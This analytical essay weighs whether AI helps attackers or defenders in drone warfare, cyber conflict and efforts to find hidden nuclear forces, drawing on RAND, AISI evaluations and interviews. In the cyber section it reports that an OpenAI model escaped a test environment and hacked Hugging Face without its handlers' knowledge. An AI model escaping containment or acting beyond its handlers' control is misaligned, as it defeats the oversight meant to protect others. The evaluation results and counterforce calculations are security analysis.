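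A one-sided advantage is not always dangerous. Van Evera thought that offensive forces could reduce the risk of war if they belonged to a state content with the status quo. That state's rival would have to know that its own actions had provoked the hostility, believe that the stronger state had no aggressive aims, and be unable to destroy the threatening forces. He considered this combination rare. If the United States led in AI, China would be unlikely to believe that American aims were not aggressive, particularly while prominent Americans describe the purpose of the lead as military superiority.

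Even a very large lead in conventional warfare would not remove the Pyrrhic victory condition if the follower could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the leader tried to destroy those weapons first, the advantage of exploiting gaps would shift from attacker to defender, because the leader would have to cover every hiding place, while the follower could retaliate from just a few that the leader missed.

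## Does AI favour attackers or defenders in conventional and cyber conflict?

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation divided war into four contests: between large numbers and better weapons, between forces that hide and the sensors that look for them, between central and local command, and between hackers and the people who defend networks. For each, they asked what would change if human brainpower no longer limited what armed forces could do. They advised the US military to use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

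They call their findings preliminary, and nobody has yet fought the kind of war they describe. Only the cyber contest directly sets attack against defence. A swarm of cheap drones can invade a country or repel an invasion, so a finding that AI favours large numbers doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit.

### Numbers against quality

The argument for numbers uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out around the time of the First World War. Suppose that two forces, of size *A* and *B*, can all shoot at each other. Each unit on the first side destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and each unit on the second at a rate *b*. A side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

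d*A*/d*t* = −*b* × *B* and d*B*/d*t* = −*a* × *A*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *a* × *A*² − *b* × *B*² stays constant throughout the battle. If this value is positive, the first side wins. Under this result, called Lanchester's *square law*, doubling the quality of every unit doubles a force's strength, but doubling the number of units quadruples it. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* contrasts this with earlier warfare, in which a force twice as large was only twice as powerful.

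ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the RAND team applied the law. One air force has 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone. The other has 950 cheaper drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. According to the equations, about 304 drones survive and all the fighters are destroyed. Each fighter destroys only about two drones on average, far fewer than nine, because the fighters are outnumbered by more than three to one.

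The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have matched a force of Me 262s. Burdette and colleagues think a ninefold advantage in quality is probably about the largest a side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

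Numbers could always beat quality, but the larger force usually cost more in total. AI may change that, because autonomous aircraft need no life support, ejection seats or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years like missiles. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team estimated that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If one side's aircraft are *q* times as effective, the other side needs √*q* times as many to match them. Against aircraft nine times as effective, it needs three times as many, which at RAND's price ratio would cost about 64 per cent as much as the smaller force. At that ratio, the more expensive aircraft would have to be 22 times as effective to be worth buying.

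These results, and ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time", depend on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can join the fight. If the battle is a series of duels, strength rises only in proportion to numbers. The 300 fighters then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and they win with about 194 left. Matching them would take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the fighters. Fighters have a similar advantage if they can shoot from beyond the drones' range or destroy them on the ground.

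Range also affects whether cheap drones help the attacker. A small drone can cross a front line but not an ocean, and a longer-range drone needs more fuel, a larger airframe and better communications. A country defending its own coast can therefore use cheaper drones than a distant invader. This supports Cogan and Panda's conclusion that drones could help Taiwan, although mainland China is close enough to use many cheap drones too. Between neighbours on land, the square law gives neither side an advantage.

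### Hiding, finding and command

AI can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any human analyst, which should make forces easier to find. It can also help forces hide. Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real units to add to the confusion. Armies have used similar deception before, as the Allies did before Normandy, but its success often depended on talented amateurs. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) had already suggested that AI might be more useful for deception than for detection.

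Part of the argument is that combining reports from several sensors is mathematically hard, because a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them. This kind of problem is *NP-hard*, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But commanders rarely need a perfect answer, and computers can often find a good one fast. A stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information that its sensors never collected.

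Decoys work only as long as they are convincing. Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys. If the enemy can't tell them apart, it has to attack all 200. If its AI classifies 90 per cent of both correctly, it will identify 18 launchers and misclassify 18 decoys as launchers, so the enemy can destroy most of the launchers with 36 accurate missiles. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would need only about 22 missiles to destroy nearly all of them. Losing 18 of the 20 launchers would decide many conventional battles, though two surviving nuclear launchers might be enough to deter an attack.

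Better surveillance should generally hurt attackers more than defenders, because attackers have to gather and move their forces, while defenders can stay still under cover. Better deception could cancel the defenders' advantage if it lets attackers hide where they are gathering.

The effect on command is less clear. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to produce neither fully centralised control of a war nor swarms that need no headquarters. Many armed forces already use *mission command*, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Headquarters and forward units each have information that the other lacks. AI can help both reason about what they know, but better reasoning does not supply the missing information.

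CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for replacing the US military's large staffs with smaller ones that use AI. It argues that large staffs are too slow and too exposed to Chinese cyber, electronic and missile attacks, and that smaller staffs with AI could make decisions in minutes instead of days. Faster decisions could equally help an attacker exploit a breakthrough or a defender close it.

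### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones and constant surveillance. On land, they seem to have helped defenders more. Drone crews can spot vehicles gathering to attack when they are still many kilometres behind the front and hit them before they reach it, so both armies increasingly attack in small groups. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that surveillance and precise weapons have changed both how armies move and how they wear each other down. Russia attacked for most of 2024 and took roughly 4,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy but used missiles and uncrewed boats to push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea.

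Attackers can still gain ground despite drones. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops surprised thinly spread Russian forces in the Kursk region, jammed their drones, and claimed to control about 1,000 square kilometres within a week. Russia recovered most of it by the following spring. Both countries also use long-range drones to destroy power stations, refineries and aircraft far behind the front. These strikes make it easier to hurt a country but not much easier to conquer it, because they do not take territory.

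Drones are only part of the reason for the slow advances. Minefields, artillery and shortages of trained infantry also stop attacks. The front had already become fairly static by the end of 2022, when small attack drones were less common than they are now.

AI's share of the effect was smaller still, at least in the first years of the war. Paul Scharre reported in a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that human pilots were flying most of the drones by remote control. These drones were useless without their communications link, so jamming was an effective defence. One response was software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight after the pilot has chosen a target. Another was to connect the drone to its pilot by a long optical fibre, which needs no AI.

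By 2026 Kasapoğlu was describing the whole process of finding and attacking targets, in which humans still give commands, as "a battle fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". AI has probably become more important since Scharre's visit, but neither account separates its effect from that of having many more drones. Asia Times reports that Russia uses AI in its Geran-2 and Lancet drones, which run on older Nvidia chips bought on the grey market. Useful battlefield AI evidently does not require the best chips, so it is harder for a leading country to keep the technology to itself.

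### What the hacking tests measured

In cyber conflict, evaluators have measured AI's abilities directly, but mostly its ability to attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which Kimi K3 fell behind the best American models. An AI agent with standard security-testing software tries to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, across several machines. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and it condenses its notes so that it can keep working.

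AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By July the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level problems in a separate set of shorter tests, each covering one skill. No model had solved any problem at that level before April 2025.

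Small improvements in the reliability of each step make long attacks much more likely to succeed. If every step has the same independent chance of success, a model that completes all 32 steps in 30 per cent of its attempts succeeds at each step about 96 per cent of the time. Raising that to 99 per cent would let it complete 72 per cent of its attacks.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office computers, so the test did not show how well it could attack the industrial equipment. A newer version later completed all the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

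AISI also tracks models' time horizons for hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from about threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

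Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate required models to succeed 80 per cent of the time using no more than 2.5 million tokens. The Last Ones allowed 100 million, 40 times as many, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The trend may therefore understate what a government with plenty of computing power could do.

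### What the tests leave out

The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools and do not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

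Even fairly weak monitoring could greatly reduce the chance that an attack with so many steps succeeds. Suppose a model completes 30 per cent of its attacks on an unguarded network, and defenders have a 5 per cent chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. Its success rate falls to about 6 per cent, although a real attacker would adapt, and some steps are much easier to detect than others. An attacker that tried 1,000 similar companies would still get into about 58, which might satisfy a criminal. But a government that wants to disable a particular air-defence network on a particular night can't switch to an easier target.

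The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can break into a real company. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure test environment and carried out the hack without its handlers' knowledge. One successful attack is not enough to estimate how often such attacks would fail, but it makes it hard to dismiss the test results as a product of artificial conditions.

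### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. Newer models should do better. *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports Anthropic's argument that Mythos can help defenders find and fix bugs before attackers find them. It also gives the usual reply that attackers need only one flaw the defenders missed, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

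Once a repair is written, every owner of the software also has to install it. Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the update. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

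AI could speed up both attacks and repairs, with different results for different systems. In this illustration, attackers used to need 30 days after a repair came out to exploit the flaw, and AI cuts this to one day. A system is exposed from the time attackers can exploit the flaw until its owner installs the repair.

| System | Time to install a repair | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed if AI speeds up only attacks | Days exposed if AI also speeds up repairs |
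|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | 5 days, or 1 with AI | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Office network | 60 days, or 10 with AI | 30 | 59 | 9 |
| Power station that shuts down for maintenance once a year | 365 days, with or without AI | 335 | 364 | 364 |

The office network ends up safer than it was before AI, but the power station does not, because the need to keep it running delays repairs. Some old equipment is even worse off because its manufacturer no longer issues repairs. Owners can still protect such systems by disconnecting them or watching their connections closely.

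AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, as a limited preview. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, that head start is long enough to patch an office network but too short to patch a power station.

### The short run and the long run

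Burdette and colleagues at RAND are optimistic about cyber defence because AI could prevent many flaws from getting into software. If programmers used it to write much safer code, attackers would have fewer flaws to find, however good their tools were. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that AI-assisted programming will sometimes produce insecure code, and that AI systems will themselves become targets. Burdette and colleagues also raise the second problem. If a company gave an AI security monitor access to its whole network, anyone who took control of the monitor would have that access too.

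*Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, gives another reason to expect AI to help defenders. It argues that attackers have less to gain from automation than defenders because cyberattacks require creative deception. An intruder has to look like a legitimate user for weeks or months, while the defender looks for unusual patterns in large amounts of data, which computers have long been good at. The tests on simulated networks do not contradict this argument, because nobody was monitoring those networks and so the models did not have to deceive anyone.

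This can be consistent with RAND's view that AI could help forces hide on the battlefield, because in both cases AI may give the larger advantage to the side that controls the surroundings, which is usually the defender. An intruder has to hide in a computer network that the defender controls, where the defender can record every action, change the layout and plant false files that no honest user would open. An army hiding its own launchers has the same kind of control over what the enemy sees. An organisation that keeps poor records of its own network loses much of this advantage.

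*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 others about the character of such conflict. It found the subject too varied for a single answer, which is a good reason not to treat a bank, a hospital and a warship as one case. Timing also explains some of the disagreement. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders in the long term.

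If both sides have similar AI, attackers will probably gain more over the next few years, and defenders should gain more over a decade or longer. Attackers gain first because models can already find and exploit weaknesses faster than many organisations can repair them. Their advantage should be largest against old equipment and small organisations. Later, safer code and constant monitoring should favour defenders, provided that they replace their old systems and the AI they install does not create as many weaknesses as it removes. Evidence for the short-run danger is much stronger, because it includes measured performance and at least one real attack. The long-run case depends on defenders doing work that many of them have put off for years.

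### When one side has better AI

In conventional war between equals, AI will probably favour defenders in the near term by making it harder for attackers to gather forces unseen. Evidence from Ukraine supports this, though it comes mostly from drones with human pilots. The longer-term balance is harder to predict. Autonomous drones would not need a radio link, so jamming would be less useful to both sides. If armies could afford enough of these drones to cover a whole front, defenders might gain further, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion.

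A lead in AI would help a country both attack and defend, but the square law limits the advantage it would get from better weapons. If American drones were twice as effective as Chinese ones, China would need only 41 per cent more drones to match them. China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it might find this easier than catching up in AI. The leader would gain more if its AI also cut production costs, or exceeded the nine-to-one ceiling that the RAND team took from history.

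A lead in hacking could also offset the follower's advantage in numbers, because thousands of identical drones may share the same flaw. If the air force with 300 advanced fighters could disable half of its opponent's 950 drones before the battle, then under the square law it would win with about 255 fighters left. The drones' owner could reduce this risk by using several kinds of software and keeping some drones offline, but this would make the force more expensive and harder to coordinate.

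In cyber conflict, a lead of a few months could have lasting effects if the leader used it to enter its rival's networks and stayed there undetected after the rival caught up. Such a lead could therefore be dangerous even if AI eventually favours defenders in general.

Military success would still depend on what the leader did after breaking in. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine switched to other channels and began receiving Starlink satellite terminals within days, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv.

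## Could AI find and destroy a rival's hidden nuclear forces?

To disarm a nuclear rival, a government would have to destroy missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines almost simultaneously. Silos are in known places but can withstand enormous blasts, while trucks and submarines are fragile but hard to find. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was eroding both kinds of protection, because sensors were getting better at finding hidden forces and weapons were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos.

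Silos and concealment can both protect missiles, but each has drawbacks. Satellites can detect a silo while it is being built, and it can't be moved afterwards. Hidden forces are at risk if an enemy learns how to find them. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because an arsenal could go from safe to exposed almost overnight without its owner knowing.

### Silos

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance, called the lethal radius, *R*. Engineers describe accuracy by the distance *C* from the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead works, its chance of destroying the silo is about

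1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²).

The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a bomb eight times as powerful. Halving *C* improves the odds as much as doubling the radius does.

Lieber and Press calculated the odds that American missiles would destroy silos able to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times normal air pressure. The table applies their results to the roughly 320 new silos that China has built, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

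| American missile | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, 1985 | 54% | 147 | 68 |
| Land-based, 2017 | 74% | 83 | 22 |
| Submarine-launched, 1985 | 9% | 291 | 265 |
| Submarine-launched, 2017 | 80% | 64 | 13 |

For decades, planners could not rely on sending two warheads at one silo, because the first explosion might destroy the second warhead, an effect they call *fratricide*. The second warhead has to arrive at least three to five seconds after the first to escape the blast and radiation. But six to eight seconds after a ground-level explosion, the debris starts to form a dust cloud that can destroy incoming warheads, and the dust takes about 20 minutes to settle.

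Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy offers a way round this problem. The worst outcome for the attacker is a near miss, which leaves the silo intact under a cloud of dust that shields it from the next warhead. As near misses become rarer, malfunctions make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A warhead that doesn't explode raises no dust, so the next one can get through.

Greater accuracy could also reduce civilian deaths, which might make a government more willing to attack. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, cites a 1986 study of an attack on American silos with half-megaton weapons. The study estimated that the explosions would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people and that radioactive fallout would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million. Pimpale calculates that a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if missiles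 typically missed by 50 metres, and that a 0.3-kiloton warhead could do so if AI helped to cut the error to 10 or 15 metres. He thinks an attack with such small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people. No intercontinental missile was accurate even to 50 metres when Lieber and Press wrote. An attacker would also have to hit bomber bases, which tend to be closer to cities.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged Lieber and Press in a published exchange, *Correspondence: New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2018). Some of the practical difficulties are much older. Leitenberg (2026) lists reliability, timing, fratricide and *bias*, an error that shifts every warhead in the same direction, among the constraints on attacking silos. The United States tests its land-based missiles between California and the Marshall Islands, but an attack on Russia or China would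 follow different routes, over the Arctic. A 0.3-kiloton warhead has to explode within about 20 metres of a silo this hard, so a shared error of 30 metres would make most such warheads miss. The same error would hardly affect a warhead of several hundred kilotons.

Silos were becoming more vulnerable before modern AI, and AI would help an attacker less against silos than against hidden forces, because everyone knows where silos are. A country can still launch its silo-based missiles before an attack lands.

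### Mobile launchers

A missile truck has little armour, so its safety depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can examine. AI is well suited to examining such data. Software can use earlier images, including those of parades in Beijing, to learn what launchers look like. It can then rule out places where a launcher couldn't be, pick out vehicles of the right size and speed elsewhere, and compare them with radio traffic. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that advanced technology was making the United States and others better able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

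Each type of satellite has blind spots. Cameras can look straight down into valleys but need daylight and clear skies. Radar works at night and through cloud, but mountains block its view of the ground behind them. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021) points out that one radar mode detects only moving targets and another covers only a limited area. It argues that analysts who overlook these limits have overestimated what the sensors can do.

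More satellites would fill some of the gaps. Pimpale reports that radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes and that even commercial ones can image moving trucks. The United States plans to build a satellite network for continuous tracking, with launches starting in 2028. Pimpale thinks a country could build such a network today without any AI advantage, although AI would help combine the images.

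The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves away. On open ground, a launcher travelling at speed *v* could be anywhere within an area of π(*vt*)² after time *t*. This table is for a launcher travelling at 60 km/h and a warhead that wrecks any launcher within 3 km. The last column is a minimum, because the circles that warheads destroy have to overlap to cover an area completely.

| Delay since last sighting | Farthest the launcher could be | Area to attack | Warheads needed |
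|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 km² | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 11 |
| 3 minutes | 3 km | 28 km² | 1 |

Cutting the delay to a third cuts the area a launcher could reach to a ninth. Attacking 100 launchers after a 30-minute delay would require at least 10,000 warheads, far more than the United States has. After a 10-minute delay, it would require about 1,100. The attacker would also need fewer warheads if launchers had to stay on roads. For a launcher confined to one straight road, ten warheads would cover everywhere it could reach in 30 minutes.

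AI can shorten the time it takes to analyse an image, but the missile still has to fly to the target. The flight takes up to 30 minutes from the United States and perhaps ten from a submarine near the coast. Horowitz objects that the launchers will have moved by the time an attacker has passed on their location and its weapons have arrived. The attacker would need to keep tracking the launchers and redirect its weapons in flight, and Horowitz thinks relying on this puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies.

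### Nets, decoys and clouds

A state can also take countermeasures to protect its hidden forces. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, traces the competition between protecting nuclear arsenals and attacking them back to the start of the nuclear age. Pimpale and Lalwani draw on his later paper, *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025), which examines how such countermeasures would work against satellites.

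The simplest countermeasure is for launchers to stay under cover when a satellite passes and drive between passes. If satellites come every 30 minutes, a launcher travelling at 60 km/h can cover up to 30 km between shelters, so 600 km of road needs about 20 shelters. If satellites come every five minutes, it needs about 120. This method fails under continuous surveillance. The attacker could also launch dummy satellites, which the drivers would have to treat as real.

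A state can also put metal mesh over its roads, which blocks radar as the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves. Cameras can see through the mesh, so the state would need opaque cloth as well. Launchers can move at night or under cloud to avoid cameras, and in mountains to make radar less effective. Decoys give the attacker more vehicles to track and make the attacker less certain which are real. In a crisis, a state could attack the satellites and move its launchers during the gap in coverage. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that this would be provocative and is less likely in peacetime.

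Pimpale estimates that a state could put many of these measures in place within a few months, but he expects the attacker to find ways around some of them. For example, satellites with lasers might detect exhaust gases leaking through a mesh tunnel, although detecting a single truck from orbit would require much better lasers and sensors. The defender could then seal and ventilate its tunnels, or use electric launchers. By that point, a missile force that had been cheap and able to use any suitable road would depend on an expensive network in known places.

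These responses require the defender to have warning. Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them without having to track them. This is the strongest part of Pimpale's case on launchers, and it does not depend much on AI. He accepts that the attacker would need months of preparation and that a leak could lead the defender to disperse its launchers.

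Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined a proposed American radar network and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Li found that fairly simple countermeasures might prevent the network from tracking Chinese launchers continuously, but that the American arsenal was large enough that China could not be sure its launchers would survive. Satellites and software have improved greatly since then, but most of the countermeasures Li considered remain available.

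### Submarines

Water blocks radar and most other signals used to find things on land, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's own noise, which is hard to separate from the noise of waves, animals and ships. AI can filter out some of this background noise, but it can't recover a signal that was too weak to reach the microphone. Active sonar sends out a sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine, but the sound also reveals the searcher's position to the submarine. Pimpale puts the range of active sonar at about 50 to 100 km.

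A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. This disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling a detector's range requires eight times the sensitivity. Ordinary detectors have a range of a few hundred metres. Pimpale reports that in 2017 China developed a superconducting detector with a range of 6 km. Extending that to 60 km would require a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity, and the detector would still have to distinguish a submarine from natural variations in the field.

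Radar satellites might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. This works best when the submarine is shallow and fast, so its captain can avoid detection by going deeper and slowing down. Lasers could detect even a stationary submarine, because light reflected from the hull returns sooner than it would if the submarine weren't there. Pimpale puts the current limit for lasers at about 200 metres and says that China is working on extending it to 500.

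Seawater makes that improvement extremely difficult. Suppose the water is very clear, and absorbs or scatters half of a laser's light every 25 metres. Light travelling 200 metres down and back is halved 16 times, leaving about one part in 65,000. Light travelling 500 metres down and back is halved 40 times, leaving about one part in a trillion, which is about 17 million times weaker. AI could help to design a better laser or process the returning signal, but it can't make the sea clearer. Cloud also blocks these lasers, and neither satellite lasers nor radar can see through sea ice.

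Underwater drones could search for submarines and follow them. Small drones attract less attention than attack submarines, and a country can build them faster. But small batteries limit how far they can travel, and engines are noisy. Water also blocks ordinary radio, which makes it harder for a drone to report what it finds. Horowitz expects these limits on size, power and communication to make it difficult to track submarines continuously, even British and Chinese ones that have to pass through known narrow waters.

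The number of sensors needed depends on how much ocean the submarines could be in. A sensor with a range of 6 km covers 113 km². If American submarines could be anywhere in 50 million km² of ocean, full coverage would take about 440,000 sensors. Covering 400,000 km², roughly the area of the Yellow Sea, would take about 3,500. Chinese submarines are therefore easier to search for if they stay near home, but China can send ships to find and destroy the sensors.

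Once located, a submarine may be easier to hit than a truck because it moves slowly. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton depth charge could destroy a submarine within about 3.6 km. After half an hour at five knots, a submarine could be anywhere in an area of 67 km², which two such weapons might nearly cover. At 20 knots, covering the larger area would take at least 26 weapons, but the submarine would also be easier to hear.

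### Could an AI lead make the oceans transparent?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes combining these methods. Radar and laser satellites would search the oceans, and underwater drones would follow the submarines the satellites found. Pimpale does not claim that any country can do this now. He sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, when a country with better AI might design and build the whole system much more cheaply. In his longer analysis, he estimates that a sufficiently large AI lead could make this possible in two to four years, while a rival would need at least five to seven years to bring new submarines into service.

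Tom Stefanick examined many of the same technologies in a 2025 study. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Stefanick found that new technology would help both submarines and the forces hunting them, but would help submarines more. Navies could, for example, use decoys or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also protect their submarines with networks of underwater sensors.

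Pimpale's main reply is that AI might not help both sides equally. If one country were years ahead, Stefanick's expectation could be wrong for that country's rival. This is a fair point, but it requires a much longer lead than the United States has had so far. If the lead is about seven months and the network takes two to four years to build, the rival will have equally good AI for most of that time. It would also see many of the satellites being launched. Even before it has new submarines, it can change its patrol routes, travel more slowly or deploy decoys with the boats it has.

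An unexpected discovery could change this assessment. Pimpale suggests that AI might help build small detectors for neutrinos, particles that escape from every working nuclear reactor and that no shield can stop. Existing detectors can contain thousands of tonnes of material because neutrinos rarely interact with matter. He admits that the most promising idea for shrinking the detectors may be physically impossible.

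### The Cold War precedent

Submarines have been vulnerable before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The US Navy laid microphones on the seabed there, using a layer of the ocean in which sound can travel for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave only a rough position, so aircraft and attack submarines searched for the submarine. Attack submarines could then follow it in the noisy water behind its propeller.

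Later Soviet missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect the submarines that carried them. In response, American ships towed arrays of microphones, and American intelligence tapped undersea communication cables. Pimpale quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who said his staff could count the Soviet missile submarines and "know exactly where they were".

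The scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy, who discussed their work with 80,000 Hours, agreed that the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise, but said this never made a disarming first strike possible. The Soviet Union also had silos, bombers and, later, mobile missiles.

This history suggests that a state may not always notice a threat to its submarines and respond in time. It also shows that a rival's advantage can disappear. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis, even though analysts generally considered those boats noisier than Russian ones.

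### Why destroying nearly everything is not enough

An attacker that has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten, if the outcomes are independent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Complete success is much less likely if the attacker must also destroy mobile launchers.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 submarines | All of 10 submarines and 100 launchers |
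|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 0.001% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One surviving submarine could devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy said that some submarines can carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile defences might intercept a few weapons that the attack missed, which is why Pimpale considers these defences essential to the plan.

Real outcomes would not be independent. Suppose a new sensor has a 95 per cent chance of working and, if it works, reveals every submarine. The attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, assuming its weapons don't fail. On average it would still destroy 9.5 submarines, but complete success is much more likely. Gottemoeller (2021) warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* of such a breakthrough, in which new sensors and data analysis might expose both mobile missiles and submarines.

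A shared error has the opposite effect. Let *q* be the chance that one hidden flaw makes the system fail, and *p* the chance of destroying each of *n* targets if there is no such flaw. The chance of complete success is then

(1 − *q*) × *p*^*n*.

With ten submarines, a *p* of 99 per cent and a *q* of 20 per cent, this comes to 72 per cent. Improving *p* can never raise it above 80 per cent. The flaw might be a failure to recognise a new type of decoy, or a change in how submarines behave during a war. If the system failed, it might miss all ten. Using several kinds of sensor would reduce this danger, but not if the same AI combined all their data and made the same mistake.

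### How sure would a leader have to be?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the attacker has to defeat silos, launchers and submarines together, while the defender can preserve some of its forces with fairly simple measures, even if its AI is worse than the attacker's. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a related argument by Edward Geist, who thinks AI could improve deception enough for deterrence to hold.

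Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who believed it would have to decide whether to bet the country on it. Let *G* be what the government would gain from a successful attack and *H* the harm it would suffer from retaliation, both compared with not attacking. If *p* is the chance of complete success, attacking makes sense on this narrow calculation only if

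*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

If retaliation would be 50 times as bad as success would be good, the leader needs to be more than 98 per cent sure. If the two are equal, 50 per cent is enough. (This leaves out the deaths in the other country and every moral objection to causing them.)

Leaders might disagree about how much retaliation they could accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker, but the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 has long influenced American policy. A government that takes the second view might consider an imperfect attack if it thought nuclear war was about to start anyway, because it would otherwise face the enemy's full arsenal.

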